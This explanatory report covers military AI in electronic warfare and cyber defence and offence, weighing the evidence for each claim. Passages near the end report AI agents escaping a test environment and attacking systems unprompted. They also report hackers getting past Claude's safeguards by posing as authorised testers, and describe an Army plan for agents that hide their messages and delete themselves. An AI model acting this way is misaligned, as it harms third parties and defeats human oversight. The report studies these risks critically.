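Machine learning has not solved the sorting problem. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) tested a neural network on simulated pulses, with about nine radars active at a time. The best version scored 0.58, where 1 is a perfect sort. It sorted 256 pulses in about 17 milliseconds, or about 15,000 pulses a second. Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues write in *AI for Electromagnetic Warfare*, a paper for the French manufacturer Thales, that a receiver may have to handle tens of millions of pulses a second. To handle even ten million, the tested system would have to run more than 600 times faster.

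A good classifier can't make up for bad sorting. If software mixes the pulses of two radars, the intervals it measures belong to neither.

### A fourth radar among three known ones

Suppose developers train a classifier on three radars, A, B and C. For each signal it calculates a raw score for each type, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

percentage for one type = 100 × e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all types

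A signal from B might score 2 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, which gives B about 94 percent. A new radar, D, fits none of the three and scores −8, −5 and −9. B still leads A by three points and C by four, so the formula again gives B about 94 percent. The percentage measures only how much better B fits than A and C, so it can be high even when none of them fits.

A novelty test measures how far a signal is from every known type. Suppose B's pulses last 10 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while A's average 2 and C's average 50. A 16-microsecond pulse from D is closest to B but six standard deviations away, so the test should mark it as unknown. But if D's operators shorten its pulses to 10.5 microseconds, only some other feature can distinguish it from B. The test may also reject a real B that is damaged or using a rare mode.

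Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals*, measured how often such tests fail. They left two to five of 11 types of radio signal out of training, then tested on all 11. One common method, which relies on softmax percentages as in the example, named 97 to 99 percent of the known signals correctly. But when the threshold was low enough to accept 95 percent of known signals, it also accepted 52 to 92 percent of the unseen ones as familiar. The worst result came in a test where one of the unseen types closely resembled a known type.

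Using the raw scores instead hardly helped, as the systems still accepted 48 to 91 percent of unseen signals. The researchers' method, which adapts a small language model, did better on average across several thresholds, but at this one it still accepted 42 to 90 percent. A high score on known signals is therefore weak evidence that a system will notice a new one.

A signal labeled "unknown" still needs checking, because new signals are rare. If 20 of 1,000 signals are new, and the test labels half of them "unknown" but also mislabels 5 percent of the familiar ones that way, only about one in six "unknown" labels will be right.

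Thales says its Com* tool for identifying communications labels unregistered signals "unknown" and suggests similar ones. An operator then decides whether to add a new type, which takes a few samples. Keeping a person involved is sensible when most alerts may be false. But Courtat and colleagues give no error rates for Com*, and their statement that its design protects it from outside attack is the manufacturer's own claim, with no published test to support it.

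### Accuracy in noise

Recognition also gets harder as a signal weakens. Engineers compare signal with noise in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the signal is ten times as powerful as the noise, at 0 dB they are equal, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times as powerful. Doubling the distance from the transmitter in open air weakens a signal by about 6 dB.

The widely used RadioML 2016.10A benchmark contains 220,000 simulated signals of 11 types at 20 noise levels, from −20 to +18 dB, according to *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026). Noise is stronger than the signal at half of these levels. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that averaged 64 percent accuracy on the benchmark, compared with 9 percent for guessing. If the model were right 90 percent of the time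 in the less noisy half, it would be right only about 37 percent of the time in the noisier half.

The average therefore doesn't show how well the model would work at a particular distance, and other models tolerate noise differently. *Seeing Radio* (2026) adapted a general vision-language model to identify signals from pictures of them. The model was about 62 percent accurate at 10 dB and more accurate with cleaner signals.

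Few studies of radar recognition use recorded signals, so White and colleagues, including a researcher at the British defence ministry's laboratory, published about two million real pulses. They recorded the pulses from a single transmitter in a chamber that absorbs echoes. The pulses can therefore test whether a model handles signals from real hardware, but not whether it can also deal with hills, buildings and dozens of other radars.

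### Learning whether a response worked

Cognitive electronic warfare uses software to interpret unfamiliar signals and choose responses to them. In outline, the software predicts what each response will do, tries one, observes what happens and updates its estimate.

Suppose the software gives a response to an unfamiliar radar a 50 percent chance of working. It tries the response and looks for a sign of success, such as the radar no longer tracking the aircraft. Developers estimate that this sign appears 70 percent of the time when a response works and 30 percent of the time when it fails. If the sign appears, the new estimate is:

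0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 70 percent

One observation proves little about whether jamming worked, because the aircraft can't see the enemy's screen. A radar may stop tracking the aircraft because the jamming worked, because its crew turned to another target, or because a second radar took over. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) describes a model in which the jammer likewise has to infer its effect from outside, with a one-step delay.

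An opponent can exploit this by faking the sign. If a radar crew pretends to lose the aircraft three times, the software in the example will raise its estimate for a response that does nothing from 50 to 93 percent. A second aircraft watching from elsewhere might expose the trick. Developers can also limit how far a few observations may move an estimate, but this slows learning from genuine observations too.

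The opponent may also be learning. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a radio that learns to avoid a jammer without access to the jammer's internal rules. The jammer changes its behaviour after each success or failure, so what the radio has learned may stop working.

In an interview summarised in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Karen Haigh, a specialist in AI for radio systems, said that armed forces have historically lagged in monitoring whether their operations are having the intended effects.

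### Learning from a single observation

Most machine learning needs many examples, but Haigh warns that a rare radar mode may be lethal before anyone has observed it several times. She wants systems that can learn from one observation by combining data with scientific and engineering knowledge. For example, developers know how signals weaken with distance, so the software doesn't have to learn that from data.

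She also suggests training a large neural network before the mission and leaving it unchanged in flight, while a much smaller part uses its features to retrain on new signals. Retraining only the small part taklittle computing power. The drawback is that software that can learn from a single observation can also learn something wrong if that observation is false.

A system that learns in flight is hard to test, because a score on held-back data applies only to the version tested, and the model changes as it learns. Haigh therefore argues that evaluators should test the learning process. They could present a series of unfamiliar signals and record how many examples the system needs to learn them, how well it still recognises earlier signals and whether its stated confidence is justified. Including some faked effects would show how easily an opponent could mislead it.

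Vedula and colleagues also warn that aircraft that encounter different signals may learn different things and so disagree about whether a radar is a threat. They add that on a test range, a system may learn the quirks of the test transmitters instead of those of the enemy radars that the transmitters imitate. Testers could check for this by holding back a transmitter from another manufacturer until the final trial.

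### DARPA's early programmes and American equipment

In 2010 DARPA began Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, or BLADE. The project aimed to detect new wireless threats, learn to jam them and assess the results in the field. These threats included radio triggers for roadside bombs. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures followed in 2012 and dealt with programmable radars whose behaviour was unknown. Lockheed Martin worked on BLADE, while BAE Systems and Leidos worked on the radar project.

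These programmes set out most of the decision loop more than a decade ago, but it has been slow to become standard equipment. *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, December 2025) reported that American forces had some cognitive tools for testing and evaluation, but that full operational use "has not happened yet". A $6.4 million Air Force contract from 2024 pays the Southwest Research Institute to develop algorithms that identify signals missing from threat libraries.

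Equipment for finding signals is further along. Since 2024 the US Army has issued limited numbers of a portable system that surveys signals, finds their direction and can jam them, and full deployment is expected by 2028. In August 2026 the Army was about to deliver nine systems that help command posts detect their own transmissions, which an enemy could use to target them, according to DefenseScoop's *Army will soon deliver first batch of detection tools* (2026). Neither delivery is evidence that the equipment learns from its effects.

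Part of the delay comes from purchasing, organization and integration more than from algorithms. *‘Integration is harder than invention’* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's view that isolated platforms no longer perform well enough and that the service needs integrated, adaptable, software-defined systems. Haigh told JED that purchasing rules and divisions between the services hold back progress more than the science does. She also said the United States has largely failed to adopt a NATO standard for sharing signal observations in real time.

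### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukrainian soldiers carry pocket detectors, such as the Tsukorok, that use a small, cheap form of threat library to recognise the radio signals of several kinds of drone and sound an alarm. Both sides keep changing their drones' frequencies to avoid jamming, so makers have to keep updating detectors and jammers. JED mentions reports that Ukrainian forces have hijacked Russian jamming signals to target command centres, but the reports don't establish that AI had a part in it.

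Since the late 2010s, Russian media have said that an automated command system called Bylina analyses the situation, selects targets and assigns jammers to them. If this is right, Bylina is more like the planning software covered earlier than a jammer that learns from the effects of its jamming. Official praise for Bylina in the press does not show how well it works.

The public evidence on China is mainly research. Wang and colleagues' corresponding author works for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state-owned maker of military electronics. Researchers from the same company also contributed to *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Han and colleagues, 2025), which uses machine learning to decide quickly where to place radars when an enemy is jamming. These papers show expertise in both recognition and protection,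 but not which methods Chinese forces use.

In June 2026, the German firm Helsing announced an autonomous aircraft for electronic attack, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Electronic attack drone unveiled by Helsing*. The announcement is evidence of what Helsing plans to sell, but buyers would still need to test the aircraft against signals its engineers had not seen.

Some armed forces may have countermeasures that use machine learning, even though there is no public proof. Armed forces have good reason to hide such systems, since an opponent who knows how a jammer learns can plan to deceive it. But secrecy also means outsiders can't tell a working system from a failed one.

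### What people can decide beforehand

Suppose a radar sends 1,000 pulses a second and changes its waveform with each one. If an officer takes two seconds to approve a jamming response, the waveform will have changed 2,000 times and the response may be useless. People can't approve each action at this speed, but they can set limits before the mission and supervise the system as a whole.

| Decision | Possible rule | Remaining problem |
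|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Jam only in one area, for one hour | Signals can travel beyond the area |
| Frequencies and power | Never transmit on distress channels | An enemy may move to a protected channel |
| Type of emitter | Jam only recognised military radars | The label may be wrong |
| Unknown signals | Record them and warn the crew | A new threat meets no jamming |
| Learning | Choose among tested responses, but invent none | The system may have no answer to a surprise |
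| Stopping | Return to the fixed library after repeated failures | The software may not notice that it is failing |

The right rules depend on where the aircraft is flying. Over open sea, a commander might let the system respond to unfamiliar radars, because few civilians depend on the signals it could disrupt. Near a busy airport, the same response could interfere with air traffic control. Frequency lists also have to protect friendly radios. A later section covers how weapons policy treats electronic attack.

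Allowing jamming based on the classifier's confidence alone is risky. If commanders set the threshold at 90 percent, the software will treat radar D as radar B, because the formula assigns B a probability of 94 percent. Adding a novelty test would prevent some of these mistakes, but the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested often missed half or more of the unseen signals. Limits on the place, time, frequency and power of jamming are more dependable, because the software can stay within them even when it has misidentified the radar.

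## Defending and attacking computer networks

Limits on where a jammer operates and how much power it uses are suitable because its signal fades with distance and stops when someone switches it off. But software in a computer network can reach another continent as easily as a computer in the same room, and a copy can keep running after the original stops. Armed forces use AI to protect their own networks and have begun to plan for AI agents that work inside an opponent's. This work consists of four tasks, which differ most in how easily people can check the results.

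| Task | What the AI receives | What it does | What it returns | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting intrusions | Records of logins, programs and network traffic | Compares them with known attacks and normal behaviour | Alerts | Investigate the alerts, though missed intrusions stay hidden |
| Investigating alerts | An alert and the records around it | Gathers evidence about what happened | A verdict, a timeline and a suggested response | Have analysts repeat some of the cases |
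| Finding and repairing software flaws | A program, often with its source code | Looks for mistakes an attacker could use, then rewrites the code | Proof that a flaw is real, and a repair | Run the proof before and after the repair |
| Operating in an opponent's network | A goal, some limits and a point of entry | Explores the network and works towards the goal | Copied data or a disabled system | Hard, because the opponent controls most of the evidence |

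The public evidence is strongest for finding and repairing flaws, where a computer can test much of the work automatically.

### Why unusual behaviour is often harmless

Traditional security software looks for known attacks, much as a threat library lists known radars, so it can miss new ones. Anomaly detection instead learns what is normal for each user or device and flags departures from it. Suppose a clerk opens 200 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 50. If the clerk's account opens 500 files in a day, six standard deviations above normal, the software raises an alert. The cause may be an intruder copying the unit's records, or the clerk preparing for an inspection.

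Most alerts are false, as in the search for missile launchers, because harmless activity is usually far more common than intrusion. If intruders control 10 of a network's 100,000 accounts, a detector that catches 90 percent of compromised accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others each day would flag 9 compromised accounts and about 500 innocent ones. At 15 minutes per alert, checking them all would take 127 hours a day, or 16 analysts working full time.

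One way to reduce false alarms is to require two warning signs, such as a login from a new country and a login from a new device. If each sign appeared by chance in 0.5 percent of innocent accounts, and the two were independent, only two or three innocent users a day would show both. But a soldier who deploys abroad and receives a new laptop shows both because of the deployment. When a whole brigade deploys, thousands of users may change their behaviour in the same week, just when an opponent has most reason to attack.

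Intruders can also look normal. Someone with a stolen password who opens 220 files a day from the clerk's own computer would not stand out. If the intruder was already active when the software learned the clerk's habits, the software treats the theft as normal.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, suggests that AI agents could observe anomalies, write incident reports and take immediate countermeasures. This would help with the second task in the table as well as the first, since an agent could find the inspection in the clerk's calendar. The briefing gives no error rates for such agents.

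### Project Griffin and automatic responses

The US Army is trying to automate both tasks in a pilot called Project Griffin. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* that agents will take in data from the Army's network sensors and respond to attacks that move too fast for human analysts. They would act through existing security products, such as Microsoft Defender. They could change firewall settings and patch flaws, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, and perhaps alone in the future.

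The Army's requirements include safeguards against mistakes. The system must distinguish threats from false positives and keep a record of every action. Administrators must be able to set the confidence an agent needs before it takes a given kind of action, stop pending higher-level actions within seconds, and undo the agents' commands.

Separate thresholds matter because false alarms do more harm once software acts on them. In the example above, an agent that disconnected every flagged account would lock out 500 innocent users a day to stop nine intruders. A low threshold makes sense for saving a copy of a suspicious file, which does little harm, but disconnecting a headquarters during a battle needs much stronger evidence. Even if a supply officer is later reconnected, an ammunition request may already have missed its deadline. An opponent who learned what triggers a disconnection could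 also imitate an intrusion and make the Army's agents shut down parts of their own network.

Lawrence quotes Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, as saying that adding "a bunch of agents roaming around" makes the network easier to attack if the agents themselves have weaknesses. Sok also asked companies to keep down the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI suppliers charge for.

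Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October from more than 100 companies that submitted proposals. The awards total $2.6 million and pay for a pilot. A fair trial would measure how many planted intrusions the AI agents stopped and how many legitimate users they interrupted.

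US Cyber Command, which runs cyber operations for the whole military, raised its budget request for an effort called "AI for Cyber Operations" from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). According to the budget documents, operators need AI to process large volumes of data and respond faster than people can alone.

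The nearly 28-fold increase starts from a very small base because 2026 was the command's first year with dedicated AI funding. The new request equals about 3.5 percent of the nearly $4 billion budget the command controls. It reflects the command's plans more than its readiness to carry them out. One official told Matishak that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing", and several others wanted the new AI chief, Ronzelle Green, to bring the scattered projects together.

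### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best baseline for the third task is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, and systems from seven teams searched for them for about 143 hours without human help. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, such as one that crashed the program. A repair had to fix the flaw without breaking the program.

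The results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and the spending figures come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, unplanned flaws found | 18 |
| Repairs for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a repair | 45 minutes |
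| Total spending on computing and language models | $359,000 |
| Spending on language models alone | $82,000 |

At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found only 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent. The totals combine all seven teams' results, so they overstate what a buyer could expect from one system.

DARPA also reported a cost of about $152 per task, but a successful task could be a proof, a repair, a verdict on a warning or a bundle of these. Dividing the total spending by the 43 flaws repaired gives about $8,300 per repaired flaw. A single efficient system might cost less, because the seven teams often searched for the same flaws, but neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

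Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's records and code in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review). They counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them repaired, whereas DARPA had counted 18 and 11. They found that reliability explained most of the gap in scores. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled two of the three leading systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, kept running and scored nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up.

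To see how much the language models had added, the researchers tried fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one breaks it. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, so about half the challenges did not need language models. The models did make a difference, though, as six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, often by working out the complicated file formats needed to reach them.

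The repairs were less dependable than the proofs. Zhang and colleagues report that 16 percent of Team Atlanta's repairs and 21 percent of the runner-up's were wrong. They also tested two simpler repair agents, and experts found errors in 38 and 46 percent of the repairs that had passed every automatic test. Some hid the symptom, for example by limiting an endless loop without fixing its cause. Another stopped a crash in an image library but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. A similar side effect in artillery software could be dangerous, and the usual tests might not reveal it.

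The competition also tested how well the systems judged alerts. They received 13 warnings about possible flaws in code, eight of which were genuine. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got ten and nine right, compared with the eight they would have scored by calling every warning genuine. Thirteen cases are too few to rank the systems, and the warnings were about code rather than intrusions, but the results suggest that in 2025 models were much better at producing testable evidence than at judging warnings without it.

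### What the 2026 models changed

Models have improved greatly since then. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined published evidence on AI and software flaws, along with more than 300,000 public vulnerability records, in *SoK*, a separate review with the same short title. They found that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, almost always without human intervention. The company gave only selected partners access to the model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have since become similarly autonomous at finding and confirming flaws.

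The effect is visible in public records, where the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026 and a growing share were serious. Researchers' reports of severe flaws at least a decade old in widely used code also became several times as frequent. Yet the time from report to repair, and from disclosure to attack, has not changed noticeably.

This combination leaves defenders with more work. If twice as many flaws are found and each takes as long to repair as before, twice as many will be unrepaired at any moment. Repairs also have to be installed, and an older study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that large organisations can take more than six months to install a patch on 90 percent of their computers. An armed force that wants to benefit from AI-found flaws may gain more from installing patches faster than from a better search tool.

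The same progress threatens the stockpiles of secret software flaws that cyber units keep for future attacks, because the units rely on nobody else finding them. According to one estimate in the review, outsiders rediscover about 5.7 percent of such flaws each year. At that rate, 56 percent would still be secret after ten years. If AI raised the rate to a hypothetical 30 percent, only 3 percent would still be secret after the same period.

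False alarms remained a problem in early 2026. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight leading models and found that, when reading source code, they often reported flaws that did not exist. The researchers concluded that a separate, rule-based check was necessary to control these errors. Their own method found more than 100 new flaws in popular open-source projects. Stronger models have come out since, but an independent check is useful for newer models too.

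### Task Force Lexington

US Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents on its networks. It set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with about eight to ten soldiers and civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The task force gives each agent the work role of a human specialist, such as a data engineer or an analyst who examines individual computers, and trains it to the same standard. When an agent makes a mistake, its trainers show it the right method and retrain it.

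AI agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They then move to the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, where people check their work and retrain them before the next task. By August 2026, Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) had 17 groups of agents searching the network every day. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that by October the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said it gradually loosens the agents' limits as they learn.

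Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. In October, Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop. Ceder also reports that every team of agents checked in with its human team daily, so "in the loop" could mean less than approving each action in advance. A daily check may be enough for an agent that only reads records, but an agent that can disconnect computers could do a lot of damage between check-ins.

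Retraining also complicates the board's work, because an approval covers only the version tested. The same problem arises with jammers that learn in flight. The board could require operators to test each new version on a fixed set of old cases before it runs unsupervised.

Eubank has said that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point". That is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks the agents have done and how closely people checked them. Even if the agents had completed 1,000 tasks without straying, their true rate of straying could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. That would be too high for a task they perform thousands of times a day.

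His most striking claim is that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so the agent would be roughly 60 times faster. But the published account doesn't identify the task or give an error rate. It is also unclear whether the officer worked on the task full time or spent weeks waiting for data, and whether the two days include checking.

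Checking the agent's findings could use up much of the time saved. If the agent produces 1,000 findings and a person needs ten minutes to verify each one, checking them all would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The job would still finish in about a month instead of six, a large gain but far less than 60-fold. To test the claim, the command could give agents and analysts the same past cases with known answers, then compare errors and total staff time.

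### A Chinese campaign run largely by AI

Human supervisors also kept some decisions for themselves in the best-documented attack by agents so far. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the hackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the operation. People's main role was to choose the targets and approve the removal of data. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was doing authorised testing for a security company.

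Some researchers doubt that the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. The percentage is also hard to interpret because it depends on how one counts the work. If software carries out 900 routine steps and people make 100 decisions, software has done 90 percent of the work by that count, even if the operation would have failed without those decisions. Still, even if people had to do 20 percent of the work, a small team could attack many more organisations than before.

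The attribution to a state-sponsored group doesn't establish that China's armed forces use such agents. General Joshua Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, told senators in June 2026 that adversaries use AI for purposes similar to America's (Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). He said his command uses it to collect intelligence, detect threats, exploit weaknesses and manoeuvre in networks, and that many pilot projects were already affecting operations. He gave no measurements of those effects and no examples of how Russia's or China's cyber forces use AI.

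### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army's plan for offensive agents is code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. Much of what is known about it comes from public pages and slides from an Army innovation centre in Georgia. Stanciuc (2026) examined them in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*. The material describes a tool that would move through networks by itself, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets", and that "must operate with minimal human oversight". In one example, the software lands on a laptop, finds other devices on the network and makes a copy of itself adapted to each one.

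After a first event in June 2026, companies submitted 65 white papers, and the Army picked one bid on 8 October. The prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work, according to the slides. But the Army had not yet awarded the contract when it picked the bid. If the six months begin with the contract, the prototype would not arrive before spring 2027.

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026), which draws on documents obtained by The Intercept, adds that the programme focuses primarily on offensive missions. "Neutralizing" a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting a threat from it. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), lists further requirements. Operators could set some triggers in advance for what to attack and where. The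 agents would report back as little as possible, hide the messages they do send, and delete themselves when finished.

These requirements conflict with the controls in Project Griffin. A defensive agent on the Army's own network can record every action and receive a stop command within seconds. An agent that rarely communicates can't request approval or receive a stop command promptly, and if it deletes itself without sending a full record, investigators may never learn what it did. Stealth is useful in an opponent's network, so the Army would have to decide how much supervision to give up for it. Agents that choose their own route could also run into another friendly team's operation, a problem described earlier.

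The Army did not answer The Intercept's questions about ECHOTRIBBLE, including how it would prevent accidental damage. It has described its guardrails only in general terms. Eubank said the command treats each agent like a human operator, with limits on what it can do, and bases those limits on what people have learned from defending and attacking networks.

Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's AI chief, went further in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. He said existing military rules already cover the danger to hospitals and schools, and that the command tests whether a model obeys them. He added that the command would never release a tool with no human in the loop. ECHOTRIBBLE could in principle meet that standard, since "minimal" oversight still includes some. Whether it does will depend on which actions require approval, which the known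 documents don't specify.

### Risks of agents that attack

Critics also worry that an AI agent could damage networks it passes through on the way to its target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked The Intercept whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because an adversary had set up its command system there, and take the utility down too. The worry is realistic, given Rudd's statement to senators that foreign adversaries frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. Many small businesses and utilities have no security specialist who could notice the damage early.

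Unlike a misdirected bomb, software that copies itself can keep spreading after it goes astray. Suppose one copy escapes into civilian computers, and each copy there makes *r* further copies on average. If *r* is below 1, the expected total number of affected computers is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), which is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the software can spread until someone stops it or it runs out of suitable computers. Slightly misjudging how common a certain device is could therefore turn a contained accident into a global one. Such an accident doesn't require AI. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

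Misattribution is a related risk. If attackers work through a hospital's server, an agent that responds to the apparent source will hit the hospital. A state that is attacked can also blame the wrong party. Suppose an American agent accidentally disables a power company in a country that is in a crisis with its neighbour. If the agent has hidden its origin and deleted itself, the country may blame the neighbour, and the United States might be unable to prove what happened even if it wanted to admit responsibility.

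Agents may also exceed their instructions. Lbath and colleagues describe how agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment in July 2026 through a previously unknown flaw, then attacked several systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Sok, the Army manager, called the Hugging Face incident a "reality check". The Intercept also lists break-ins to Australian government computers, malicious uploads to the software library RubyGems and an attempt to hack the US Education Department. It reported that no one had told the agents to attack in any of these cases.

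David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told The Intercept that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, said current models lack the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. He added that if the software around them is badly built, they may pursue a goal in ways their operators did not intend.

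The incidents support Marcellino's concern, though they don't show how often an Army agent would stray. The companies ran enormous numbers of agents, and nobody has published a count of comparable tasks from which to calculate a failure rate. An Army agent might have a narrower job and better limits. But it would already have permission to attack something, so its mistake would be choosing the wrong target, a much smaller departure from its orders than attacking when nobody asked.

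Where an AI agent's limits are enforced matters as much as how strict they are. On its own network, the Army can block the agent's connections from outside the agent, which works even if the agent ignores its instructions. In an opponent's network, the Army has to rely mostly on limits built into the agent, such as an expiry time, a maximum number of copies and a list of permitted systems. A convincing trial would place imitation hospital and utility networks between the agent and its target, cut the agent's link to its operators, and count how often the agent touched those networks.

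## Mental workload and the quality of human review

People check most of the output of military software. An analyst confirms a detection, a battle manager corrects a plan, and soldiers at Army Cyber Command review what their software agents have done. These checks work only if the reviewer has attention to spare. In psychology, cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory. An overloaded reviewer can still click "approve" or "reject" without really checking the output, and an observer may not notice the difference.

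### What a reviewer can keep in mind

Working memory holds the information a person is using. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research that puts the limit of working memory at about four "chunks" when people can't rehearse them. A chunk is anything a person treats as one item. An experienced officer may remember "a tank company moving north" as one chunk, while a recruit has to remember the vehicles, their number and their direction separately.

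An officer reviewing a strike may have to consider five things: the target's identity, the age of the last sighting, the weapon's blast radius, a nearby clinic and the position of friendly troops. The officer doesn't have to memorise them if one screen shows all five, but if each is in a separate window, the officer may forget the age of the sighting while looking up the blast radius.

Reviewers also need situation awareness, which psychologists usually divide into three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. High load can impair noticing without any outward sign. Under acute stress, attention narrows to the main task, and people may miss a genuine warning at the edge of the screen. The planners who forgot parts of their briefing documents during DASH 3 had a related problem. Moderate stress can improve performance, though, so the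 aim is a manageable load rather than the lowest possible one.

### Measuring workload

Researchers measure workload in three main ways. The simplest is a questionnaire. A common one, NASA's Task Load Index, asks people to rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Questionnaires are cheap, but people usually fill them in after the task and can't report a warning they never noticed.

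Task performance gives more direct evidence. Evaluators can count errors and delays, or add a small second task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. If responses to the light slow, the main task is probably taking more attention. Evaluators can test situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking operators where the nearest aircraft was heading. The second task and the freeze both interrupt the work, so they suit exercises better than combat.

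Physiological measures of workload include heart rate, eye movements and electrical activity in the brain. Conklin and colleagues report that combinations of such measures estimate workload with more than 90 percent accuracy in the laboratory. The equipment is awkward to use on a submarine or in a vehicle, and fear or climbing stairs can also raise heart rate. A good trial would combine the methods, because a crew may report a comfortable workload while missing a third of the errors planted to test them.

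### From clerical work to checking

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope behind much decision support, which is that software will take over technical details and people will spend more of their time on larger choices, such as whether a strike complies with the laws of war. This depends on what commanders do with the time saved.

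Suppose each case takes an analyst 30 minutes of copying and formatting and 10 minutes of judgement. In an eight-hour day, the analyst finishes 12 cases and spends two hours on judgement. If software removes all the clerical work and the caseload stays the same, the analyst has 40 minutes to think about each case. If the commander instead assigns enough cases to fill the day, the analyst gets 48 cases with the same 10 minutes each, and has to make judgements for eight hours without a break. Clerical work, though dull, gives people pauses and a chance to become familiar with a case.

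Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of pressure to cut both time and people. They also warn that staff may cross-check less because they believe the system has already checked everything.

Checking work is also different from doing it, and people may like it less. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak or to concentrate on borderline cases. The study examined how people experienced the task, not how many errors they caught. The stakes were lower than in war, but the time pressure was similar to what Israeli officers described, which was about 20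 seconds for each of Lavender's recommendations.

### The time available for each decision

A staff's average review time is easy to calculate:

minutes per decision = reviewers on duty × minutes available ÷ number of decisions

One reviewer making 1,000 decisions in 24 hours would have 1.44 minutes for each. Twenty reviewers sharing those decisions would have 28.8 minutes for each, but only if they all worked the full 24 hours without sleep.

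| Arrangement for 1,000 decisions in 24 hours | Minutes per decision |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, working all day and night | 1.44 |
| Twenty reviewers, all working day and night | 28.8 |
| Twenty reviewers in three equal shifts | 9.6 |
| The same shifts, with two people checking every decision separately | 4.8 |
| A single lawyer on duty at all times, who must see every decision | 1.44 for the lawyer |

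The last row shows why the number of staff can mislead, since adding ten analysts doesn't give the lawyer any more time. Decisions also arrive unevenly, so a staff that averages ten minutes per decision may have only two during an attack.

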